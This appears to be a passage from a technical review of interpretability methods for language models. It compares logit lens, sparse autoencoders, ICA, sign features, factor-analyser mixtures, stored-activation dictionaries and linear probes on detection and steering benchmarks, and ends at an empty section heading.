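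The logit lens has known faults, which are worst in early layers, where Riggs was working. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that it systematically favours some tokens over others. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models of very different sizes differed by less than 0.01 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often just the current input token in more than half the layers. One cause is that models represent the same information differently at different depths. The tuned lens corrects for this with a linear map and an offset, trained for each layer to match the model's final prediction. It was more accurate than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models.

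Reading only the first few tokens can also mislead. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (2024) describes a latent in GPT-2 Small whose top tokens were pairs of capital letters, but over the whole vocabulary it raised all-capitals tokens of any length. Another latent scored highly for promoting boys' names, but on closer inspection it raised titles such as "Mr", lowered words associated with women, and was often active on punctuation after "he" or "his".

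Even a perfect list of tokens would cover only the feature's direct effect on the output. A feature can also act through later layers that read it and write something else. *Query Lens* (2026) includes these indirect effects, and also uses the encoder direction to find which tokens activate the feature. Some features that had seemed meaningless under the logit lens then gave coherent sets of tokens. So a feature may be real even when the logit lens returns nonsense, as it did for Riggs's MLP latents.

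### The first baselines

Riggs's collaborators supplied the missing comparisons within weeks. They needed to score how interpretable each direction was so that they could compare directions without choosing examples by hand. They took the method from OpenAI's *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), in which one language model explains a neuron and another tests the explanation. Cunningham and colleagues' version of simulation scoring works as follows.

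1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and record the latent's coefficient at every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations and ask it to explain when the latent is active.
3. Give GPT-3.5 only the explanation and ask it to predict the coefficients in ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random.
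4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real coefficients. This is the interpretability score.

The first five latents in their dictionary for layer 1, in arbitrary order, illustrate the range of scores. The explanation "parts of individual names, especially last names" scored 0.33, one about the letter "W" scored 0.55, one about the number 5 scored 0.57, and one about legal terms scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than guessing. For comparison, Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports that neurons in one layer of OpenAI's study averaged 0.147.

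A low score can result from a poor explanation. In *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* (2023), the first of the comparisons, GPT-4 explained one MLP latent as "the dollar sign symbol", which scored 0.38. The latent was also active on the signs for pounds and euros, so a broader explanation would probably have scored higher. The method can also give high scores to explanations that are too broad. *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) describes a latent that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator that predicts activity on every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation.

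Scoring top and random fragments together nearly hid the learned directions' advantage. In the first comparison, at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, they scored no higher on average than the residual stream's individual coordinates, which supposedly mean nothing. Some coordinates stay high throughout a passage, such as one made up mostly of numbers. Suppose such a coordinate has values of 6, 5, 6 and 5 in a top fragment and 1, 0, 1 and 0 in a random one. A simulator that predicts 8 for every token in the top fragment and 0 for every token in the random one gets a correlation of 0.98, although it explains none of the variation within either fragment. When the researchers scored top and random fragments separately, the learned directions beat every baseline on both.

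Cunningham and colleagues then extended the comparison to all six layers of Pythia-70M, with 150 features from each method. The baselines were the stream's coordinates, random directions and two standard statistical methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are as far as possible from a Gaussian distribution. The sparse autoencoder's features scored far higher than all the baselines in the early layers, but ICA did about as well by layer 4, and the autoencoder had hardly any advantage in the last layer. ICA was the best of the baselines, even though it was trained on only about 4 million vectors because it converged slowly. Researchers have since reassessed ICA.

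They also tested two ways the comparison might have been unfair. First, a latent with a negative bias stays inactive when the projection is weak, which removes noise, whereas a PCA direction is active on half of all possible vectors. So they let only a fixed number of PCA and ICA directions be active at each token, matching the autoencoder's average. This change removed only a small part of the difference in scores. Second, they scored on random fragments alone. This lowered all the scores, but the learned features still did better, especially in early layers.

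The weak result in late layers may mean that the dictionaries are worse there or that the scoring suits those layers badly. Cunningham and colleagues point to a latent in the last layer that the logit lens translates into various closing parentheses. Its function is obvious from its output, but the texts that activate it include dates, acronyms and ordinary phrases, which are hard to sum up in one sentence. Simulation scoring doesn't measure output, a limitation OpenAI had acknowledged. A neuron active on full stops might predict a capital letter or count sentences, and the explanation would be the same in both cases. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested OpenAI's most confident explanations by intervention and found little or no causal effect of the kind they implied.

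### Patching names into a sentence

Activation patching is a more direct test of what features do. A researcher runs the model on two sentences, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other and observes how the prediction changes. Cunningham and colleagues used indirect object identification, a task with sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The model should continue with Bob, the name that appears only once. In a second version, Vanessa replaces Bob.

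They ran Pythia-410M on the Vanessa sentence and saved the coefficients of all latents at one layer. Then they ran it on the Bob sentence and, at every token, changed a chosen set F of latents to their saved values:

x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ, summed over the latents j in F

Here cⱼ is the latent's coefficient in the Bob sentence, c̄ⱼ is its coefficient in the Vanessa sentence, and fⱼ is its direction. Suppose a latent for "Bob" has coefficients 6 and 0 in the two sentences, and a latent for "Vanessa" has 0 and 5. Patching both subtracts 6 times the first direction and adds 5 times the second. The rest of the vector doesn't change, including whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

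Cunningham and colleagues asked how few latents have to change before the model predicts as if it had read the other sentence. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) explains that earlier work on GPT-2 Small measured success by the difference in log-probability between the two names in the sentence. Cunningham and colleagues instead used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the predicted probabilities of all tokens and is zero when the two predictions are identical. They used an existing search algorithm to rank the latents by how much patching each one helped, averaged over 50 sentences, and ranked the PCA directions separately in the same way.

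At layer 11, the sparse dictionary reached a given divergence with fewer patches than PCA and with smaller changes to the activation vectors. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the benefit came from sparsity and not just from having more directions. However, sparser dictionaries reconstruct less of the vector, so patching could not change some of the information about Bob, and the divergence stopped falling sooner. PCA does not have this limit, because patching all of its directions replaces the whole vector.

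This is better evidence than removing a single direction, because it includes a comparison and a specific target change. But the evidence is narrow, since the task involves names, which even a small model represents clearly, and the algorithm chose the latents on the same task. Cunningham and colleagues expected other behaviours to depend on similarly few features but said this needed more work.

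### From Pythia to Claude 3 Sonnet

Pythia-70M is a very small model, and its features mostly represented words. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported comparable results for a model with a single layer, but it was still unclear whether the method would work on a model in commercial use. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tried it on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the dictionary captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

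Many of the new features were abstract, unlike any of Riggs's. The best known responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was, on average, the most active latent in the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Another latent responded to errors in computer code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, similar bugs in C and Scheme, and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose, so a label such as "typos" would have been wrong even though it fits the first example.

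The checks were larger versions of the ones Riggs had used. For each of four features, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activating examples, drawn from the whole range of activation, matched the feature's label. The examples with the strongest activations all matched closely, and those with weaker activations matched less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. They had picked these four features for their clear meanings, so they also compared 100 random latents with 100 random MLP neurons by simulation, and the latents were significantly more interpretable on average. Most latents weren't copies of neurons either, since for 82% of a random sample, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the latent above 0.3.

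To test effects on the output, the researchers mostly set a latent to a chosen value instead of removing it. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Raising the code error feature on a correct program made the model invent an error message. Setting it to a strongly negative value on a faulty program made the model predict what the program would output without the bug. The researchers had labelled these features from the texts that activate them, then intervened where the features were inactive, so the results were a real test of the labels. But ten times the maximum is far outside the feature's normal range, so the direction's effect there may differ from its effect in ordinary text.

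Even the largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of the latents were dead, which left some 12 million in use. Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often it occurred in the text. The chance passed one half at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of living latents. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion living latents. A dictionary can still represent a rare concept without its own latent by combining several broader ones, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would for New York City.

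## Searching for directions by their statistics

Independent component analysis (ICA) came closest to the sparse autoencoder among the baselines that Cunningham and colleagues tried in 2023. Such methods have become more attractive as dictionaries have grown. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) estimate that the first Gemma Scope suite required saving roughly 20 pebibytes of activations and used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Direct search needs far less of both. It relies on the unusual distribution of projections onto a feature's direction when the feature is active on few tokens.

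### Why a selective feature has heavy tails

The projections of activation vectors onto a random direction tend to follow a Gaussian distribution, because the direction overlaps slightly with many features and each projection is a sum of many small contributions. Along the direction of a selective feature, the projections are near zero at most tokens and large at a few, so their distribution has a narrow peak and a long tail.

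Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are:

excess kurtosis = average of (z − z̄)⁴ / (average of (z − z̄)²)² − 3

Here z is the projection at one token and z̄ is the average projection. Subtracting 3 makes the value zero for a Gaussian distribution. Multiplying every projection by the same nonzero number does not change this value.

If a feature has a coefficient of 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, and nothing else contributes to the projection, the projection has a mean of 0.01. Active tokens lie 0.99 from the mean and inactive tokens 0.01. The fourth powers of these distances average 0.00961 across tokens, and their squares average 0.0099. The kurtosis is therefore 0.00961 / 0.0099², or 98, and subtracting 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian, gives an excess kurtosis of 95.

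In a real residual stream, other features interfere. We can treat the interference as independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The noise has no excess kurtosis of its own, but it adds to the variance and so dilutes the tail. For a feature with coefficient a on 1% of tokens, the result is

excess kurtosis = 0.00931a⁴ / (1 + 0.0099a²)²

The table also gives the values for a feature that is ten times rarer.

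| Coefficient | Active on 1% of tokens | Active on 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 23.5 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 60.6 | 81.1 |
| Any, without noise | 95 | 995 |

Direct search therefore first finds strong features, meaning those with large coefficients. Excess kurtosis depends on the size of the coefficient relative to the noise along the same direction, so a coefficient of 1 against noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 also gives 23.5. A sparse autoencoder's loss depends instead on the coefficient's absolute size. Kurtosis misses some common features entirely, since a feature active on about 21% of tokens has an excess kurtosis of zero, however large its coefficient.

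A search can also create a heavy tail where there is no feature. For example, a search over a million vectors of Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 Small's stream, could pick a direction that points at one of them. That vector's projection would be about 28, enough on its own to raise the excess kurtosis to about 0.6. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the excess kurtosis would be about 5. A feature with a coefficient of 2 would be hard to distinguish from such false positives. Measuring the kurtosis again on new text would identify the false positives.

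### How ICA Lens fits a layer

Liu and Han applied ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, one layer at a time.

1. Save the activation vectors of a million randomly chosen tokens from Pile-10k.
2. Divide each vector by its length. This step, row normalisation, stops the few tokens with enormous vectors from dominating the fit, but it also discards any information in the length.
3. Centre the data by subtracting the average vector.
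4. Whiten the data. A matrix K turns the vectors into new coordinates that are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1. Every direction now has the same variance, so variance can no longer favour one over another.
5. Rotate. An algorithm called FastICA looks for a rotation W whose axes give distributions as far from Gaussian as possible. Each axis is a component.

The rotation can separate features because mixing them makes the distribution more Gaussian. If two independent features have equal variance and an excess kurtosis of 95 each, the direction halfway between them has an excess kurtosis of 47.5. An equal mixture of 100 such features has an excess kurtosis of only 0.95, and turning the axis towards any one feature raises the kurtosis. FastICA measures non-Gaussianity with log cosh instead of kurtosis. Log cosh grows much more slowly than a fourth power, so a single extreme token has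 less influence.

FastICA improves the rotation through repeated updates, and the usual rule accepts the result only when every component has stopped changing. On language models, a few slow or oscillating components can make the whole layer fail. Liu and Han therefore added a fallback that accepts a layer if 95% of its components have settled and marks the rest as unstable. Without row normalisation, the strict rule accepted only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Normalisation raised this to 8, and adding the fallback raised it to 10. If a layer still fails, they refit it with half as many components.

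The fit yields two matrices. The reading map R = WK converts a normalised, centred vector into component scores. The writing map D, the pseudoinverse of R, converts scores back into a vector. The two contain different directions whenever features overlap. For example, suppose a model stores two features in a plane along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The direction (1, −0.75) reads the first feature without picking up the second, because its dot product is 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (0.6, 0.8). But adding more of the first feature to the stream means adding (1, 0).

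The columns of D form a dictionary, since we can use them to rebuild the vectors from the scores. But the search did not optimize for reconstruction or require most scores to be zero. Scores can also be negative, and a component's positive and negative scores may correspond to different things.

### Kurtosis and context

At every layer of the three models, the ICA components had clearly higher excess kurtosis than the decoder directions of public SAEs, which had higher excess kurtosis than random directions. The gap between ICA and the SAEs mainly shows that the ICA fit worked, since ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The comparison also favours ICA because it uses projections onto ICA's reading directions but onto the SAEs' decoder directions, which pick up more interference.

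The comparison with random directions does not rule out that the search found high kurtosis by chance, because the random directions did not come from a search. Chance is unlikely to explain most of the components, though, since about three quarters of the 150 that Liu and Han later labelled have an excess kurtosis of at least 10. The higher values for SAE directions are more informative, because SAE training does not optimise kurtosis directly, although a sparsity penalty tends to raise it.

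To find out how much text a component needs, Liu and Han measured its effective receptive field. They took the tokens where the component's score was more than half its maximum, usually about 20. For each one, they gave the model only that token, then the last two tokens ending there, then the last three, up to 11. They recorded the shortest fragment at which the component was again among the 15 strongest with its original sign, and averaged the lengths. Early layers consist mostly of components that need a single token. Components that need more context become more common with depth, although the ones that need the most context are often most common in the middle layers.

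Components with higher kurtosis tend to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. In GPT-2 Small, a component for the word "after" has an excess kurtosis of 298 and needs one token, while one for discussions of video games has 31 and needs 3.2 on average. This may help explain why Cunningham and colleagues found that features with higher kurtosis had higher interpretability scores, since features tied to a word or short phrase are easy to recognise from a few excerpts. Someone who inspects the components with the highest kurtosis first will also mostly see components for words.

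### Labelling 150 components

Liu and Han drew 50 stable components at random from each model, and expert annotators labelled the side of each with the strongest score. The annotators read high-scoring examples, proposed a label, and then wrote sentences that should or should not activate the component. The "after" component scored −22.7 on "The puppy ran after the ball" and 1.5 when "through" replaced "after". The video game component scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon, but only 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about when to leave before dinner.

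The annotators labeled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence, 8 with medium confidence and 7 with low confidence. The other 8 were unclear. The most common type, with 54 components, was tied to a particular word. Other components responded to phrases, Turkish text, legal citations or a repeated label whose number increases.

Low kurtosis was a warning sign. Of the ten components with an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, only one received a high-confidence label, while three had low confidence and six were unclear. ICA has to fill its set of axes even when no strongly non-Gaussian directions are left, so some components may be there only to complete the set.

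A second expert then tested the 127 confident labels with new sentences and found 121 supported, 6 partly supported and none wrong. This is weaker than an independent check, because the second expert had seen the first expert's labels and both knew the method. Liu and Han give no comparable figure for SAE latents or random directions, so we can't tell from the 85% success rate whether ICA's components are easier to label than those.

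A more recent method could make such labelling easier to verify. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and Spiesberger, 2026) describes a language model trained to write text that strongly activates a given direction. Anyone can check the text by running it through the original model. For Qwen3.6-27B, the generated texts activated 89% of the SAE features held out of training. A person or a model must still identify what the texts that activate a direction have in common.

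### Sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation

A component's label is weak evidence of how useful the component is for detecting or removing a concept. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes two measures that test this usefulness with labelled texts.

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents contain information about a concept, such as whether a news article is about world affairs. For each latent, the researcher averages the activations over each article and compares the mean for world news with the mean for other news. The researcher then trains a linear probe on the k latents with the largest difference and measures its accuracy on new articles. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, probing raw coordinates of the stream instead of latents gave an accuracy of 0.65, and probing the latents of any SAE that Karvonen and colleagues tested gave significantly higher accuracy.

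Liu and Han split each ICA component into a positive and a negative side and ran the test on eight datasets. ICA was competitive with public SAEs in all three models. It also beat PCA, which suggests that non-Gaussianity is a better guide to concepts than variance.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether the latents for one concept can be removed without damaging others. The researcher trains a probe for every class, sets the N latents most relevant to one class to zero, and measures how much each probe's accuracy falls:

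TPP = drop for the target class − average drop for the other classes

If accuracy falls by 20 percentage points for world news and by an average of 5 for the other classes, the score is 0.15. ICA scored higher than public SAEs when N was small or moderate, but the SAEs matched or outscored it when N was larger. Liu and Han point out that ICA has far fewer components than an SAE, so removing N of them removes a much larger share and is bound to disrupt other classes too.

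The TPP result deserves little weight. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that with N of 50 or more, the score fell during training for every SAE tested, as if training made them worse. On synthetic data, where the true features are known, TPP with N = 10 had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well the SAEs recovered them. Chanin advises against using TPP. Liu and Han cite this audit and treat TPP only as a supplement to their other evidence.

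Sparse probing did better in the audit. Its correlation with the recovery of true features ranged from 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks that involved features the SAEs could have learned. But with 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. ICA and SAEs can therefore get similar probing scores even if one recovers the true directions better. Chanin tested only SAEs, so it is also uncertain how well sparse probing ranks an ICA basis against them.

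### Overlap with SAEs, and the limits of ICA

For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the SAE decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity, ignoring the sign. Most components had a moderate match. Among the 50 labelled components from GPT-2 Small, the lowest similarity was 0.10, the median 0.44 and the highest 0.75. For comparison, a random direction's best match among 30,000 other random directions in 768 dimensions would be about 0.15.

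The component that responds to "water" has a cosine of 0.10 with its nearest SAE latent, and that latent was inactive on the component's top example. The "after" component is the median case, with a cosine of 0.44. Its nearest latent was more active than any other latent on the component's top example, so a component and a latent can behave very similarly even at that cosine.

The comparison also revealed a doubtful SAE label. An ICA component in Gemma 2 2B seemed to track stories centred on women, but the public label of its nearest SAE latent was about encouragement. The latent's activation was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's hobbies, 77 when the sentence was about a man instead, and 41 when the man's hobbies were cars, football and video games. This pattern fits the ICA component's label better than the latent's public label.

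If ICA and the SAE both find a direction, that is some evidence that it isn't a product of either method's objective. The evidence is not fully independent, because both methods favour directions that are active on few tokens. An ICA component with no SAE counterpart could be a feature the SAE missed or an accident of the ICA fit, and we can't tell which from the cosine similarity.

ICA's main limit is that it returns at most as many components as the stream has dimensions, which is 768 for GPT-2 Small. If the stream holds more features than that in superposition, ICA cannot give each its own component. It returns even fewer components on difficult layers. Standard FastICA reduces the number by dropping the directions with the least variance before it rotates, so it can lose a feature that contributes little variance. Liu and Han therefore recommend ICA as a low-compute first look that helps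 researchers decide where a large dictionary is worth training.

### Reading the signs of raw coordinates

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) use even less compute by skipping the rotation. They keep the model's original coordinates and record only whether each is positive or negative. They run every token in the vocabulary through the model separately and group tokens with similar sign patterns. For example, the tokens most similar to "France" split into names for Paris and names of other countries. A feature in this method is a set of coordinates with a required sign for each, typically 44 coordinates at the layer they studied in Gemma 3 4B. A token's score is the share of these coordinates that have the required sign. The method needs no dictionary because it doesn't rebuild the vectors.

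The main experiment replaced every coordinate in the final activation vector with its sign, +1 or -1. Across four models, this preserved between 56% and 94% of the accuracy of the top five predictions for the next token. Shuffling the signs among the coordinates reduced that accuracy to zero.

This result shows that sign patterns carry a lot of information, but not that the original coordinates are special. A vector with Gaussian coordinates has a cosine similarity of about 0.80 with the vector of its signs. The same would hold after a random rotation, so signs along arbitrary axes might work nearly as well. The result also doesn't show that single coordinates are meaningful. When Nalagatla and colleagues flipped the signs of a feature's coordinates inside a running model, they had to flip about 200 to 500 of them before the related tokens became less likely.

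On four sparse probing datasets, a probe using one sign feature reached 84% accuracy, against 89% for a probe using one latent from an SAE for Gemma 3 4B. With 50 features, the two were equally accurate. A document-level topic is therefore spread over many sign features, while a single SAE latent often captures much of it.

### Mixtures of factor analysers

Some concepts may correspond to a region of activation space rather than a single direction. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model this with a mixture of factor analysers, which describes the activation vectors as a collection of overlapping Gaussian clouds. Each cloud has a centre μ and a small set of directions W, called loadings, along which vectors near that centre vary most:

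x ≈ μ + Wz

The coordinates z give the vector's position within the cloud. One cloud in Llama-3.1-8B is centred on the word "National", and its loadings distinguish sports leagues from committees and historic registers.

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures of up to 32,000 clouds, each with ten loadings, on 100 million activation vectors. Training starts from ordinary clusters, then adjusts the mixture by gradient descent to make the observed vectors as probable as possible. The centres and loadings together form a dictionary that rebuilds the vectors without an autoencoder or a sparsity penalty.

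One test used RAVEL, a benchmark in which an intervention has to change one fact about an entity, such as a city's continent, without changing its other attributes. On Gemma 2 2B, the mixture scored 85.7 for continents, compared with 71.7 for an SAE and 84.2 for a leading method that learns its directions from labelled data. The mixture and the SAE also used labelled data, to train a mask that chose which parts of each dictionary to change. Using only the centres gave about the same score as the full mixture, so the information about continents lay mainly in which cloud a vector belonged to.

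These results are hard to compare with lists of features. A centre is a location, and Shafran and colleagues steer the language model by moving a vector part of the way towards it instead of adding a direction. The subspace spanned by a cloud's loadings is well defined, but the individual loadings are partly arbitrary, because rotating them within that subspace leaves the model of the data unchanged.

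### Dictionaries of stored activations

A dictionary can also consist of activation vectors taken directly from the model. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) builds one by going through a sample of text and trying to reconstruct each activation vector from those already stored. The reconstruction uses matching pursuit, which picks the stored vector that best matches the target, subtracts its contribution and repeats on what remains. If the final error exceeds a chosen threshold, ITDA scales the activation vector to unit length and adds it to the dictionary, so a lower threshold gives a larger dictionary.

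ITDA takes about 1% of the time needed to train an SAE. For two Pythia models, ITDA dictionaries built from 1.2 million tokens generally preserved the model's predictions better than ReLU SAEs trained on hundreds of millions of tokens, though not as well as TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, they were substantially worse than the available SAEs. ITDA's speed allowed Leask and colleagues to build dictionaries for the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. In Liu and Han's sparse probing tests, however, ICA consistently did better than ITDA.

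Each entry is labeled with the text and token that produced it, but the label can be misleading. One entry for the 70-billion-parameter model came from the word "a", yet the texts that activated it most were about helping students with homework. If activation vectors are sums of features, a stored vector contains every feature that was active at its token, including those for the word itself, its grammatical role and the topic. The procedure doesn't separate these features, so an entry may be useful for reconstruction without corresponding to any single feature.

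## Searching for a known concept from labelled examples

ICA and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) return directions that someone then has to interpret. A researcher who already has a concept in mind, such as harmful intent in a user's request, can instead collect texts with and without it and look for a direction that separates the two groups of activation vectors. They can also use the labels to measure how well a direction detects the concept. In most comparisons of this kind, simple directions have beaten SAE latents.

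### From labels to a direction

The simplest method subtracts one average from another:

v = (average activation vector with the concept) − (average activation vector without it)

The result is the difference-of-means direction. As an invented example, suppose a model stores harmful intent along (1, 0) with a coefficient of 2, and the presence of a question mark along (0.6, 0.8) with a coefficient of 5. Four texts cover every combination:

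| Text | Activation vector | Dot product with (1, 0) | Dot product with (1, −0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Harmful question | (5, 4) | 5 | 2 |
| Harmless instruction | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless question | (3, 4) | 3 | 0 |

The harmful texts average (3.5, 2) and the harmless ones (1.5, 2), so their difference v is (2, 0). This is exactly the direction in which the model stores harmful intent, because question marks are equally common in both groups and their effect cancels out. But v is a poor detector, since the harmless question scores 3 and the harmful instruction only 2.

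A linear probe is usually a logistic regression. It learns a vector w and an offset b such that

probability of the concept = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

fits the labels as well as possible, usually with a penalty on the length of w. On these four texts, a lightly penalised probe ends up close to (1, −0.75), which ignores the question mark and separates the groups perfectly. However, it is a poor direction to add to the stream. It equals 1.56 times the harmful-intent direction minus 0.94 times the question-mark direction, so adding it changes both features.

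Difference of means assumes that the two groups differ, on average, only in the concept. A probe assumes that a flat boundary separates the groups, and uses anything that helps predict the labels. Both methods go wrong if the harmful texts are all instructions and the harmless ones are all questions. That leaves only the first and last rows of the table, and both methods return the direction (−1, −4), which mostly detects the absence of a question mark. A harmful question scores −21 along this direction, far below a harmless instruction, which scores 0.

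With an SAE, the researcher can pick the latent whose average coefficient differs most between the two groups, as in sparse probing, and steer with its decoder direction. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) instead combines the decoder directions of the k latents with the largest differences, on the reasoning that the result should carry fewer unrelated properties than a difference of means. Both methods assume that the dictionary contains a latent for the concept, or at least a few. They can also select a latent for the question marks, which would separate the groups perfectly, but the researcher may notice the mistake by reading the texts that activate it.

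### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these methods in *AXBENCH* on 500 concepts, with 144 training texts for each. They took the concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents and had a language model write the texts. They tested two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B.

The detection score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each of the steered model's answers from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer with a 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The table gives averages over the four layers.

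| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent with the best AUROC in training | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts only | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent whose label is the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Much of the SAEs' poor detection came from the latents' published labels. Choosing a latent by its performance on labelled texts instead of its published label raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. The remaining gap to the probe is small, and the task was easy. A classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, reached 0.914, so a method can score well here without finding anything the model computes beyond the words in the text.

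Good detection also didn't imply good steering. The probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but its steering score was less than half as high. One would expect this from the example above.

### 113 datasets and four hard conditions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions in which SAE latents should have an advantage. When examples are few or unreliable, a probe on thousands of raw coordinates can easily fit noise, and a probe on a few meaningful latents is less able to. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or a name belongs to a basketball player. Their main tests used the last token's activation vector at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

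For the SAEs, they used sparse probing with 16 or 128 latents. To avoid crediting SAEs with wins due to chance, they imitated a practitioner who must choose a method before seeing the test data. This practitioner trains five kinds of ordinary classifier, picks the best on validation data and records its test score, then repeats this with SAE probes added to the options. With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

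SAE probes didn't help under harder conditions either. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, but SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in either case. They also flipped up to half of the labels. Since the validation labels were then wrong too, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage. In eight tasks where the test texts differed in form from the training texts, for instance by being in another language, the SAE probe often did worse than logistic regression. Across eight SAE designs, newer ones did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

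One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, and the French phrase didn't activate it at all. The label was too broad, which English examples could not have shown.

An earlier report from Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Its probes used each latent's maximum over all tokens instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also let the ordinary probes combine tokens, using learned weights.

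In one unusual case where SAE latents did well, a single latent that responds to ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels of CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A majority vote of three language models suggested about 25% of the labels were wrong. The latent and logistic regression were about equally accurate overall, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the sentences with apparently wrong labels. It probably did better on them because a single latent has little freedom to fit wrong labels. The researchers could also find mislabelled sentences by looking at where logistic regression disagreed with the labels.

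### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team described testing probes on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They trained the probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts from a set of harmful requests and a set of ordinary instructions. To some harmful prompts they added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a model to comply, for example by having it play a character. They made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless framings that hadn't appeared in training.

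A probe on the full activation vector had an AUROC of 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts, better than probes on a few latents. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a probe on a few latents would have less capacity to pick up incidental patterns. Single latents couldn't even fit the training set. Probes on several latents were almost perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap.

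Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. When the team trained a full linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original vectors, its score fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts but by only 0.002 on familiar ones, so a test on familiar prompts alone would have shown almost none of the loss.

The comparison slightly favoured the linear probe, because the team had used SAE latents to clean the data. In an early version of the data, one of the latents that best separated the groups responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other differences in format before training either kind of probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where a latent with an AUROC of 0.82 responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human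 ones in a space. They also found this shortcut with an ordinary probe, by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at what activated it most.

After these and other negative results, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority, although it expected SAEs to remain useful for some tasks.

### What losing to a probe implies

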